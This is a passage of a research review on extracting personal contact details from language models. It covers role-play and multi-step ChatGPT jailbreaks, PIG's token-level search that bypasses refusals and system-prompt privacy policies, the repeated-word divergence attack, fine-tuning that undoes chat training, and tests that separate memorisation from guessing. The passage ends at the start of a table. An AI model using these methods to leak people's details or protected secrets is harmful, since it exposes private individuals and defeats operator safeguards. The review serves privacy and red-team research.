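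| Prompt | Frequent Enron addresses (88): answered | Correct | Correct at least once in five tries | Infrequent addresses (100): answered | Correct | Faculty addresses (50): answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 (0%) | 8% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (0%) |
| Role-play | 46 | 26 (30%) | 61% | 50 | 0 | 10 | 2 (4%) |
| Multi-step | 85 | 37 (42%) | 80% | 97 | 0 | 48 | 2 (4%) |
| Multi-step, model picks | 83 | 51 (58%) | 78% | 98 | 0 | 44 | 2 (4%) |
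| Multi-step, vote | 83 | 52 (59%) | 78% | 98 | 0 | 44 | 2 (4%) |

The table counts a reply as "answered" if it contains something in the form of an email address. By that measure, the multi-step prompt overcame nearly all of the refusals. When asked directly for the frequent Enron addresses, the chatbot gave none in its first replies, but five tries produced the correct address at least once for 7 of the 88 people.

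The attack did not recover any phone number in full. With the multi-step prompt, the chatbot gave a number for 101 of 300 people whose numbers appear in the Enron emails, and for 20 of 50 professors. In 15 of these 121 answers, at least six consecutive digits matched the real number. These were usually the area code and the next three digits, which many people in the same place share.

Persuading the model to answer more often mostly produced more wrong answers. Under the role-play prompt, 26 of the 46 frequent Enron addresses it gave were correct (57 per cent). Under the multi-step prompt, which invited the model to guess, 37 of 85 were correct (44 per cent). For the professors, the number of answers rose from 10 to 48, but only 2 were correct in each case. For the infrequent addresses, the model gave 97 answers and none was correct.

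Voting raised the number of correct Enron addresses from 37 to 52 because the correct address was often the most common of the five answers. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence of memorisation, but the inference is weak because a model that applies a company's usual address format will also repeat the correct address.

Repetition may not fully explain the contrast between the frequent and infrequent addresses, because the frequent ones are also easier to guess. They all share Enron's domain, and most combine a first name and surname in a fixed pattern, while the infrequent ones belong to other domains. Huang and colleagues had excluded Enron's domain from their tests for this reason. Li and colleagues list the problem as a limitation and write that success with such addresses does not necessarily imply memorisation. The 59 per cent therefore measures how often the attack produced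 a correct address, and an unknown share of those addresses were guesses.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence of memorisation. The researchers asked for the text of 50 Enron emails by one sender and supplied details such as the recipient, date and subject. Most attempts failed, but the multi-step prompt recovered one email of several paragraphs word for word. Nobody could guess that much text from a subject line, so the model had almost certainly trained on the email.

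The researchers then repeated the contact-detail tests on three open chat models with 7 billion parameters. None gave any of the 88 frequent Enron addresses when asked directly. Under the multi-step prompt, Vicuna gave 59 addresses, 3 of them correct, and Llama 2 gave 28, 8 of them correct. In a separate test, New Bing answered direct questions far more accurately, probably because it could search the web.

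### Automating the search for a jailbreak

The multi-step attack uses one fixed text, which a developer can train a model to refuse. *PIG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a new prompt for each question. First, GPT-4 identifies the person and the type of detail in the question. A program then writes several versions of the question about invented people, each with an invented answer, and places these examples before the real question. Finally, an automated search alters the examples token by token until the model answers.

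The search cannot aim for the phone number itself, because the attacker does not know it. It aims for an opening that agrees to the request and stops just before the detail. If *C* stands for the invented examples, *Q* for the question and *R′* for that opening, the search tries to minimise

L(C) = −log P(R′ | C, Q)

A lower value means the model is more likely to start by agreeing. The search raises the first of the two factors above but cannot directly raise the second.

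In each round, the method uses the model's internal values to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce L most, and lists 256 candidates for each position it may change. It makes 512 variants of the examples, each with one replacement, and keeps the variant with the lowest L. It then sends the new prompt to the model. The search ends when the reply contains something that looks like the requested detail, or after 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues ran three versions of the method and combined their results. The first could change any token, the second only the tokens in the invented names and details, and the third only the 64 tokens with the largest estimated effect.

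An earlier method, GCG, starts its search from random tokens. PIG starts from plausible examples instead, which cut the initial loss to about a quarter of GCG's.

The search requires white-box access, which the researchers had for four open chat models. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, they reused prompts that had succeeded on the open models. In one test, they put invented secrets, such as bank account numbers, in the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives it. In half of the setups, the system prompt also included an instruction to follow a privacy policy. In the other test, they asked the open models for real email addresses from the Enron corpus, with either no examples or five examples of other people's addresses in the question.

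| Model | Secret in system prompt | Same, with privacy policy | Enron, no examples | Enron, five examples | Enron, five examples, no jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 91.4% | 0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 47.0% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99.6% | 0% | 41.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 77.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
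| Claude 3.5 | 85.7% | 31.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The rates close to 100 per cent come from the first test, in which the secret was already in the model's input. They show that a jailbreak can make a chatbot copy out text its operator wanted it to protect, but they are not evidence of memorisation.

The Enron results are more relevant to training data, especially those for prompts without examples. None of the four models refused these prompts, and every reply contained an ending such as ".com", which the researchers counted as an approximate match, but no address was correct. Getting past the refusal was therefore not enough to recover a memorised address.

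With five examples, the jailbreak raised the share of correct addresses by an average of 27 percentage points over the same question without it. The automated search explains only part of this gain, since a set of 29 older prompt techniques from *Jailbroken* scored between 38.5 and 65 per cent on the same test and beat PIG on Mistral and Vicuna. Examples can also reveal a company's domain or address format, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their results with addresses outside the training data. As with the attack on ChatGPT, the correct answers are probably a mixture of memorised and guessed addresses.

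PIG also showed that refusal rates can be a misleading measure of privacy. In the first test with the privacy policy, an automatic classifier labelled 94.3 per cent of Llama 2's replies as refusals, although the attack obtained 91.4 per cent of the secrets. In one example, the model gave the secret and then apologised at length for being unable to share it, so a test that checks only for refusal wording would count the reply as safe.

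### What is known about current models

The chatbots in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. More recent evidence comes mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included requests for personal data in its standard test of disallowed content. OpenAI said its recent models were close to perfect on this test. In both personal-data categories, the differences between the GPT-5 reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, were small enough to be due to chance. A separate jailbreak test covered crime, violence, sexual content, and a combined category of abuse, disinformation and hate. The reasoning model resisted at least 99.5 per cent of the attempts in each category, but none of them concerned private contact details.

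OpenAI planned to stop publishing the standard test because it had become too easy. The main safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, covers eight categories of harder requests, from extremism to self-harm, but has no row for personal data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. Astra still refused at high rates, so its resistance extends to some attacks it was not trained on. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly at high rates to single harmful requests in general.

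Given these results, the 2023 prompts would probably work less well now. But the results don't measure how often chatbots refuse requests for a private person's phone number, and results for one subject may not apply to another. In *Jailbroken*, for example, one role-play prompt got GPT-4 to answer most of the harmful requests but neither of the requests for personal information.

With GPT-5, OpenAI began to train models on whether their output is safe, rather than on whether to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's reason was that refusal training can be brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. The change could also help protect contact details, since a private address is the same output however the request is framed. OpenAI, however, emphasises the benefits for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a detailed answer can be dangerous even when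 a general one is safe.

Refusals still matter because training data can contain personal information even after filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It says that filtering reduces the personal information in the training data, but does not say that filtering removes all of it.

Repeated attempts also help a jailbreaker, just as they help someone querying a base model. A model that resists 99.5 per cent of independent attempts would have only about a 28 per cent chance of resisting all of 256. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI let attackers adapt over several turns and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

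## Why can endless repetition or confusing input make a model recite training data?

In a jailbreak, such as the role-play prompts that researchers tried on ChatGPT, the attacker tries to get the chatbot to reveal a particular person's details. Other attacks, without asking for personal information, push an aligned model out of its assistant-style answers and into unrelated text, a shift researchers call divergence. Most of that text is nonsense or ordinary prose, but some is training data copied word for word, occasionally including phone numbers and email addresses.

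### How repetition made ChatGPT recite

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, first tried an older method on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). They gave it random five-token snippets and asked it to copy each one and continue writing. Only 0.02 per cent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from the web. The figure was 0.85 per cent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related non-conversational OpenAI model. Either the chat model had memorised far less, or its later training kept memorised text out of its answers.

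The researchers then asked the chat model to repeat a single word endlessly. It typically wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text, a small fraction of which was training data. Only words that form a single token had this effect, and the most effective drew out over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues checked the output against public datasets instead. They merged four training datasets, including the Pile, into nine terabytes of text and built a sorted index for fast searching. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched the index exactly. To choose that threshold, they looked at news articles written after the datasets, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from quotations, and doubled that number. When the researchers searched the web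 by hand for 494 outputs, they found memorised text in 150, but the index had flagged only 70.

Queries costing about $200 recovered over 10,000 distinct passages. A later version of the paper reports 27,171 for the same budget. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long.

The attack raised the share of memorised text in the output about 150-fold, to roughly 3 per cent. The baseline was the test with random snippets, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users saw training data.

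A second test showed how well the chat model's training had concealed what it had memorised. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It produced the exact ending in only 3.5 per cent of cases, although it had already written all of the passages in full. The instruct model completed 75 per cent of them. A developer who ran only this test on the chat model would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised very little.

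### How much of the output was personal information

Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of the outputs for personal information. They used pattern detectors to find phone numbers, email addresses and street addresses, and a language model to find less regular items such as names with birthdays. Then they looked up each item in their index. Roughly 3,000 outputs contained something that looked like personal information, and in 85.8 per cent of these the information also occurred in the index. That is about 2,500 outputs, or 16.9 per cent of the 15,000.

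Both figures apply only to gpt-3.5-turbo under the repetition attack, not to the open models in the same paper or to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The categories were also broad and included web addresses and social media handles. The details mentioned elsewhere in the paper belonged to dozens of individuals, far fewer than 2,500.

The check shows that a string exists somewhere in nine terabytes of web text, but not that it belongs to the person named beside it. Under the 50-token rule, long passages are very unlikely to match by chance, but a common name or a well-known web address can.

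The later version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), gives a narrower count that excludes names and web addresses. Pattern detectors found a phone number or email address in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5 per cent. The detectors counted text that looked like contact details, whether or not it was a verified leak.

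### The repair and what it left open

One of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July the team found that long stretches of the output also appeared in the Pile. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90-day wait. According to the 2025 version, this particular attack no longer works.

The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes between patching an exploit and fixing a vulnerability. A developer can block this exploit by training the model to refuse endless repetition, or by filtering out prompts and replies that repeat a word many times. Neither measure fixes the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised its training data and can diverge.

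Tests on other models support the distinction. The repetition attack failed on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35 per cent of the tokens in those outputs were memorised. They came from 23 documents. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested also diverged, some often, but they hardly ever recited training data. For two Pythia models, divergence led to memorised text in less than 0.05 per cent of cases.

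Two years after the original attack, Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described the company's own version of the test. The Gemini 2.5 models still diverged about 59 per cent of the time. Roughly 0.2 per cent of the text they produced after diverging was memorised, and Google saw no personal information in it.

Fine-tuning proved a more general way to undo a model's chat training. In the 2025 paper, researchers used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to train chat models on 1,000 examples of continuing a text from its opening words. The models went back to completing text instead of holding a conversation. The researchers then prompted them with random snippets and counted only memorised passages that were not in the fine-tuning examples.

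| Model | Memorised tokens before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on documents from the Pile | After fine-tuning on passages already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The 16.87 per cent in the table is a share of tokens and covers text of every kind. It matches the earlier figure for personal information only by coincidence. Only three of these outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4 contained phone numbers or email addresses.

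Fine-tuning can still make newer models reproduce training data, at least from books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. According to the summary *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, the models reproduced up to 90 per cent of the paragraphs from books outside the fine-tuning data. A well-known book may appear many times in a training corpus, unlike most people's phone numbers.

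### Why repetition makes a model diverge

Nasr and colleagues suggested that repetition returns a chatbot to plain next-token prediction. In pretraining, developers join many documents into one long sequence, with a special marker between documents. The text before a marker does not help predict the text after it, so the model learns to ignore the earlier text. OpenAI prevents users from typing this marker, but a long run of one word may have the same effect, making the model drop the conversation and begin a new document.

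Nasr and colleagues found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta. As a token repeated, certain internal values at its position came to resemble those of the marker that opens a text. They also measured how suddenly gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which reports token probabilities, stops repeating. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent after several thousand repeats. They could not explain the difference.

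*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to how models treat the first token of a text. For each token, a model's attention layers take a weighted average of information from that token and the tokens before it. In many models, the first token receives far more weight than its content warrants. Researchers call this token an attention sink and think it helps the model write fluently.

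A sink forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token, which it can distinguish because that token has nothing before it and so can attend only to itself. In a slightly later layer, one or two neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the model's internal representation of the token. These values attract attention in later layers.

Repetition disrupts the first of these steps. Suppose ten tokens of instructions precede *n* copies of one word, and the layer weights every token equally. The copies then supply *n*/(*n* + 10) of the average, which is 50 per cent for 10 copies and 98 per cent for 500. More copies bring the average closer to what the layer would compute if the word stood alone, as a first token. Yona and colleagues proved that the model's representation of the last copy converges on that of the single word as *n* grows. The layer therefore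 marks the copies as first tokens, and the same neurons turn them into sinks.

The researchers found such neurons in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The false sinks formed after about 450 repeats in Llama 1 and about 4,000 in Llama 3. Switching the neurons off shrank the large values, which shows that the neurons cause them. The researchers also tested a patch that holds the neuron at its normal level for every token after the first. The patch stopped the divergence in the Llama examples they show and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

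This account fits the finding that only one-token words worked on ChatGPT, because the proof concerns repetitions of a single token. The fit is imperfect because Yona and colleagues also created sinks in Llama 2 with different tokens that the first layer processes similarly. A filter that looks only for repeated words would miss such input, though Yona and colleagues did not measure how often such input makes a model leak. Some words create no sink in Llama 2 however often they are repeated.

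Neither account explains why models recite training data. Yona and colleagues write that it remains unclear how training data leaks through attention sinks, and their main example, from a Pythia model, paraphrases a web page instead of copying it. LLaMA 7B diverged without reciting anything. A return to next-token prediction also cannot fully explain ChatGPT's recitation, because the attack extracted about three times as much memorised text from ChatGPT as random snippets did from the instruct model.

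Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times, and they found that training repeatedly on data made smaller models leak more of it. Such training would explain how much ChatGPT had memorised, but not why repeating one word makes the model recite it.

### Confusing a model on purpose

Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, looked for a signal that separates recitation from other kinds of divergence. They settled on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token *u* a probability p(u), the entropy in bits is

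H = −Σ p(u) × log₂ p(u)

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, its prediction has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. With four equally likely tokens the entropy is 2 bits, and with 100 it is about 6.6 bits.

Ko and colleagues gave 500 prompts to Llama 2 70B, each asking it to repeat a token. The model diverged in 78 per cent of cases. They report that sustained high entropy came before memorised text, and conclude that this state is necessary for recitation but does not guarantee it.

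The evidence for "necessary" is thin. In the main results, repetition produced an exact match in only one of 500 outputs from this model (0.2 per cent). In two other attacks, average entropy was higher just before memorised text than at the start of outputs without any. The gap was small when the input was random tokens (6.64 against 6.10 bits) and larger in the fine-tuning attack (7.21 against 3.81 bits).

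The confusion-inducing attack is designed to produce this signal. An automated search changes the tokens of a short input one at a time to raise the model's average entropy across it. The search is a version of GCG, which PIG also adapted to find jailbreaks, and it requires white-box access. The resulting input looks like gibberish and doesn't name anyone.

For aligned models, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on questions paired with answers to other questions and left out the usual chat format. The table gives the share of 500 outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens found in public training data. For the three chat models at the bottom, only the last column includes the fine-tuning.

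| Model | Simple repetition | Random tokens | Confusion-inducing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 0% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 10.8% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |

On the base models, optimised input had at least twice the success rate of random tokens, which had done far better than repetition, so raising the model's uncertainty seems to help. On the chat models, the fine-tuning made more difference than the optimised input. Random tokens reached 2.4 per cent on Llama 2 Chat after the same fine-tuning, while optimised input without it reached 1.2 per cent. Ko and colleagues also report rates of up to 18.8 per cent for chat models, but those allow up to 10 wrong tokens in 50. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the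 exact-match rates are a better measure for personal information.

They did not count personal details. The recited passages they show include an encyclopaedia entry on a film, a history of an ice hockey league and the standard text of a software download page. Passages like these have many near-copies on the web. The attack is therefore good evidence that large models can recite training text without being given any of it, but weak evidence about whether they recite contact details.

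### What untargeted recitation means for one person

All of these attacks are untargeted, apart from some uses of fine-tuning, so the attacker cannot ask for a particular person's details, such as those of Odile Marrash, the fictitious chess club secretary. The choice of repeated word gives the attacker slight control over the subject of the output, since words such as "book" tended to produce literature.

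The chance that one particular person's details appear is small if the model has memorised many people's. Suppose 16.9 per cent of outputs contain one real person's details, and the model draws them evenly from a million people. Marrash's number would then have about a 0.25 per cent chance of appearing in 15,000 outputs, and an attacker would need about 4 million outputs for an even chance of seeing it. The figure of a million is invented, but the real pool was clearly large, because over 93 per cent of the memorised strings that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT appeared only once. A model also doesn't draw evenly, so a few people would be much more exposed than the rest.

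An attacker looking for Marrash would therefore gain almost nothing from the repetition attack. It would be more useful to a spammer or fraudster who wants working addresses and does not care whose they are, because 85.8 per cent of the apparent personal information in ChatGPT's output passed the check. The multi-step jailbreak let the attacker choose the person, but many of the addresses it produced were wrong.

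Mireshghallah (2025) opens the talk *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization* with the ChatGPT attack and calls verbatim memorisation of pretraining data "overrated". This is reasonable for contact details that are still online, because an attacker can look them up. It is less reassuring for someone who has had a page taken down, or whose details reached the training data from a private source. Researchers cannot confirm leaks from private sources by searching an index of public text, so the published rates leave them out.

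Fine-tuning can let an attacker target particular memorised passages. When Nasr and colleagues gave a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of passages that ChatGPT was known to have memorised, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75 per cent of them. It did so for about 4 per cent of excerpts from books, which may or may not have been in the training data. An attacker targeting Marrash would still need the true prefix from the club's page.

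## How much of the reported leakage is memorised rather than guessed?

Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the model produces a correct phone number or email address, but the model may have guessed it rather than memorised it. Many email addresses follow a predictable pattern based on the person's name, and a prompt may already contain most of a phone number. Estimates of the memorised share of correct answers range from almost none to most, partly because some details are much easier to guess than others.

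### Four possible outcomes

Suppose someone asks a model for the contact details of Odile Marrash, the fictitious chess club secretary whose number is 555-0142. If the model gives any details, there are four possibilities.

| Outcome | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A real detail that the model memorised | It gives 555-0142, which it saw in training | It does better on people in its training data than on similar people outside it |
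| A real detail that the model guessed | The club builds its officers' email addresses from their names, and the model does the same | It does equally well on people it has never seen |
| An invented detail | It gives 555-0199, which is nobody's number | The number does not exist |
| A real detail attached to the wrong person | It gives the treasurer's number as hers | The number exists but belongs to someone else |

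The usual checks distinguish only some of these cases. Searching the training data for an email address will find a memorised address, but it can also find a correct guess or someone else's address. Comparing the answer with Marrash's true details shows whether it is correct, but not whether the model memorised or guessed it.

Researchers seldom sort wrong answers by whether they belong to someone else. When Huang and colleagues styled the prompt as a forwarded email, the largest GPT-Neo model wrote an email address for all 3,238 people in the test set, and 40 were correct. The researchers did not report how many of the other 3,198 belonged to someone else.

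### Measuring what the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues propose measuring how much of the answer is already in the prompt. They call this overlap a cue. For a target *s* and a prompt *p*, it is

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

LCS(s, p) is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that appears in both the target s and the prompt p, and |s| is the length of the target. A cue of 0 means the target and prompt share no characters, and a cue of 1 means the prompt contains the whole target.

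For phone numbers, the researchers compare digits only. Suppose a web page gives a chess club's fax number as 555-0142 and then its phone number as 555-0143. A prompt that stops just before the phone number already contains 555014, the first six of the phone number's seven digits, so the cue is 6/7, or about 0.86. A model could guess the last digit by chance one time in ten, and more often if it has learnt that offices tend to have consecutive numbers.

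For email addresses, they convert the text to lower case, remove spaces and punctuation, and drop endings such as ".com". They calculate one cue for the part before the @ sign and another for the domain, and average the two, weighted by length. If Marrash's address were her full name at Gmail, a prompt with her name would contain all 12 letters of the first part. The word "email" in the prompt would contain four of the five letters in "gmail". The cue would be 16/17, or 0.94, even though the prompt never mentions Gmail.

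To control for cues, the researchers set a threshold and calculate the success rate only for targets whose cue falls below it. They argue that successful extraction is evidence of memorisation only if it persists when cues are low.

The measure counts only the longest run, so it can miss a number that the prompt gives away in several pieces. It can also score an address as easy to guess when part of it is hard. If Marrash's name makes up 12 letters of an address and the other 8 are the domain of an obscure firm that the prompt doesn't mention, the cue is still about 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude the address, even though a model that produces the right domain has probably memorised something.

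### Results on three multilingual models

Luo and colleagues tested mGPT2, which has 560 million parameters, and two versions of mGPT3, with 1.3 billion and 13 billion. All three models were trained on mC4, a public web corpus, so the researchers could check which details they had seen. They collected about 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number from pages in 32 languages. They kept a page with several names only if one clearly belonged with the email address, for example because the two matched, so the selection favours addresses that are predictable from the name.

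In the true-prefix test, each model received the 100 tokens before a personal detail and generated up to 15 more under greedy decoding. The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent).

| Model | Detail | Number correct | Success rate | Average cue when correct | Average cue when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3 13B | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
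| | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3 1.3B | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2 560M | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

For targets with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell close to zero for both types of detail. Many of the prompts that produced correct phone numbers already contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the correct number by only one or two digits. Half of the largest model's 118 correct phone numbers came from French pages, which had many near-duplicate numbers.

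The phone result is the more informative of the two. The phone numbers the model missed had an average cue of only 0.18, so the test included many low-cue numbers, and the model reproduced hardly any of them.

The paper's main text reports correct phone numbers only at high cues, but its appendix lists exceptions. The largest model reproduced an English phone number with a cue of 0.20, a Swedish one with a cue of 0.33 and a Belarusian email address with a cue of 0. A model is very unlikely to guess four-fifths of a phone number, so these were probably memorised, unless the prompts contained the digits in separate pieces. These are three of 645 correct answers. There could be a few more, because the appendix gives only averages for most languages.

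Prompts containing only the person's name, or the name and one other detail, produced even less. Across six templates, the 13-billion-parameter model got 172 email addresses right, including 143 Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. It got 12 phone numbers right, all in Russian, and each time the prompt included the person's email address, which contained the phone number's digits. English templates raised the number of correct email addresses to 307, 273 of them at Gmail. Luo and colleagues suspect that the "mail" in "email" steers the model towards Gmail.

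A high cue shows that the model could have guessed, but not that it did, so the comparison with unseen people is stronger evidence. The researchers collected another 16,826 samples and removed any whose address appeared in the training data. At each cue threshold, the model was about as successful with the remaining samples as with details it had trained on. If memorisation had contributed much, the model should have done better on the details it had seen.

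They also tried eight methods of membership inference, which means deciding whether a given passage was in the training data. They used about 24,500 passages containing email addresses, half of them from the training data. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.60, but the researchers replaced any score below 0.5 with one the same distance above it, so even pure guessing would average slightly more than 0.5. When they set the methods to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unseen passages, the methods flagged only 1.3 to 1.7 per cent of the training passages. These weak results rule out widespread memorisation strong enough for these methods to detect, but a handful of memorised addresses would barely change the averages.

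### Whether this holds for other models

Luo and colleagues conclude that guessing from cues explains previously reported leaks better than memorisation does. The evidence is good for the mGPT models, but their conclusion also covers other models on which other researchers ran their own controls and got different results.

Huang and colleagues' comparison with unseen addresses implies that guessing accounts for only about 6 of GPT-Neo's 40 correct answers to the forwarded-email prompt. They also checked the correct addresses against 28 common ways of building an address from a name, and 42 of the 285 produced from a 200-token true prefix fitted none of these patterns. Those 42 would be hard to guess, though a prefix that long may sometimes contain the address itself.

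*Leak It* (2026) reports a similar test on Pythia models, using 500 documents from the Pile that contain real identifiers. A standard Pythia model reproduced identifiers from 17.2 per cent of the documents. A control for what the context alone reveals reduced this to 12.8 per cent, about three-quarters of the original figure. Larger models reproduced more identifiers, but the control figure stayed between 5.6 and 6.4 per cent at every size, so easier contexts do not explain the increase.

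Another way to separate memorisation from guessing is to test details that follow no naming pattern, such as IP addresses, the strings of numbers that identify devices on a network. Nobody can work out an IP address from a person's name. Subramani and colleagues found that the two largest Pythia models they tested reproduced more than 14 per cent of the IP addresses in their sample. But the sample was small, some IP addresses are standard values that appear in many software manuals, and the researchers did not control for cues.

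The Hubble experiments can separate memorisation from guessing because Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times, from zero upwards, each synthetic biography appeared in the training data. A model's accuracy on the biographies left out of the training data shows how often it guesses correctly, so any improvement with more copies must come from memorisation. This is the clearest evidence that models with up to 8 billion parameters memorise personal details, but it doesn't show how much of the leakage from real web pages is memorised.

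Luo and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-J-6B, using the Enron emails. The model reproduced 333 addresses from true prefixes. The average cue was 0.77 for these addresses and 0.55 for those it missed. That gap is about half the size of the gap for mGPT3, so cues explain less of the difference between success and failure. The same model had produced 374 verified Enron addresses per run from a blank email header, which contains no name to copy, though it may have guessed some.

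A likely reason the results differ is how often the addresses were repeated in the training data. The addresses in Huang and colleagues' test set occurred a median of 6 times in the Enron emails, and the 40 that GPT-Neo got right occurred a median of 20.5 times. An address on an ordinary web page may occur only once or twice in a much larger corpus such as mC4. Luo and colleagues' results may therefore be a better guide to the risk for most people, while the Enron results may be a better guide for people whose details appear many times.

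Larger Pythia models leaked far more real email addresses in tests by Makhlouf and colleagues, but larger models may also be better at guessing. Szep and colleagues found that larger models produced more of the personal details in their datasets even when the models had not been fine-tuned on those datasets. Attributing a higher count to memorisation therefore requires a control at every model size.

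The largest model in any of these controlled tests had 13 billion parameters, and none was a current commercial chatbot. Luo and colleagues also did not test fine-tuned models, attacks that use a model's internal values, or specialised extraction methods. They gave each model one attempt per prompt, but in other studies repeated sampling raised success rates several-fold. Their finding is therefore more useful as a warning about how to count leaks than as an estimate of how much today's models have memorised.

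### The ChatGPT results under cue control

The multi-step jailbreak obtained 52 of 88 frequent email addresses at Enron's own domain, and none of 100 infrequent addresses at other domains. Li and colleagues say their prompts shared no text with the details they were testing for. By Luo and colleagues' measure, the prompts did overlap with most of the Enron addresses, because those addresses were built from the person's name, which the prompt contained. On that measure, the cue for a 12-letter name would be at least 0.7, and it would be 1 if the prompt also named the company.

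A test limited to cues below 0.5 would exclude nearly all of these addresses. The 52 correct answers would then provide almost no evidence of memorisation, though that would not prove that ChatGPT guessed them.

Details with only a few possible answers raise the same problem. Nakka and colleagues altered the internal values of open models and counted a subject as exposed if any of 66 configurations produced the correct answer. A model could often meet that standard by guessing.

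### Whether a correct guess does less harm

Luo and colleagues treat leaks that depend on cues as a limited practical risk. Their argument is strongest for contact details. An attacker who has the club's fax number can try neighbouring numbers, and one who knows Marrash's employer can send the same message to five likely addresses. Using the model saves them a little effort but provides almost nothing they could not have worked out themselves.

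A fraudulent email that reaches Marrash does equal damage whether the model memorised her address or guessed it, but the remedy differs. Removing her page from the training data can prevent a model from memorising the address, though not from guessing it by combining her name with a common format.

The argument is weaker for sensitive facts. A guess about someone's health or sexuality may be impossible to check by sending an email, and it can cause harm whether or not it is right. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes information a system has seen about its users from what it infers about them, because people may accept its use of the information but not the inferences. By that standard, a correct inference from harmless facts could be more intrusive than repeating a fact the system has seen.

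### Graders that count invented details as disclosures

Jailbreak studies often produce too many replies for people to read, so researchers have other models grade them. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works. The researchers combined 70 types of personal information, 50 people and 55 jailbreak strategies into 25,000 prompts. The information ranged from email addresses to passport numbers and medical records, and most of the people came from the Enron emails. They sent each prompt to five models and collected 125,000 replies.

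All five target models were open and fairly small, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Three were ordinary chat models, and two were versions that other developers had modified to remove refusals.

The researchers compared two kinds of grader: guard models, which developers train to flag unsafe text, and general language models prompted to act as judges. They also built PrivacyEvalClaw, an agent that can consult guard models, decode text and ask follow-up questions before deciding. People labelled 350 of the replies, 218 as disclosures and 132 as non-disclosures. The table shows how often each grader agreed with these labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

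| Grader | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
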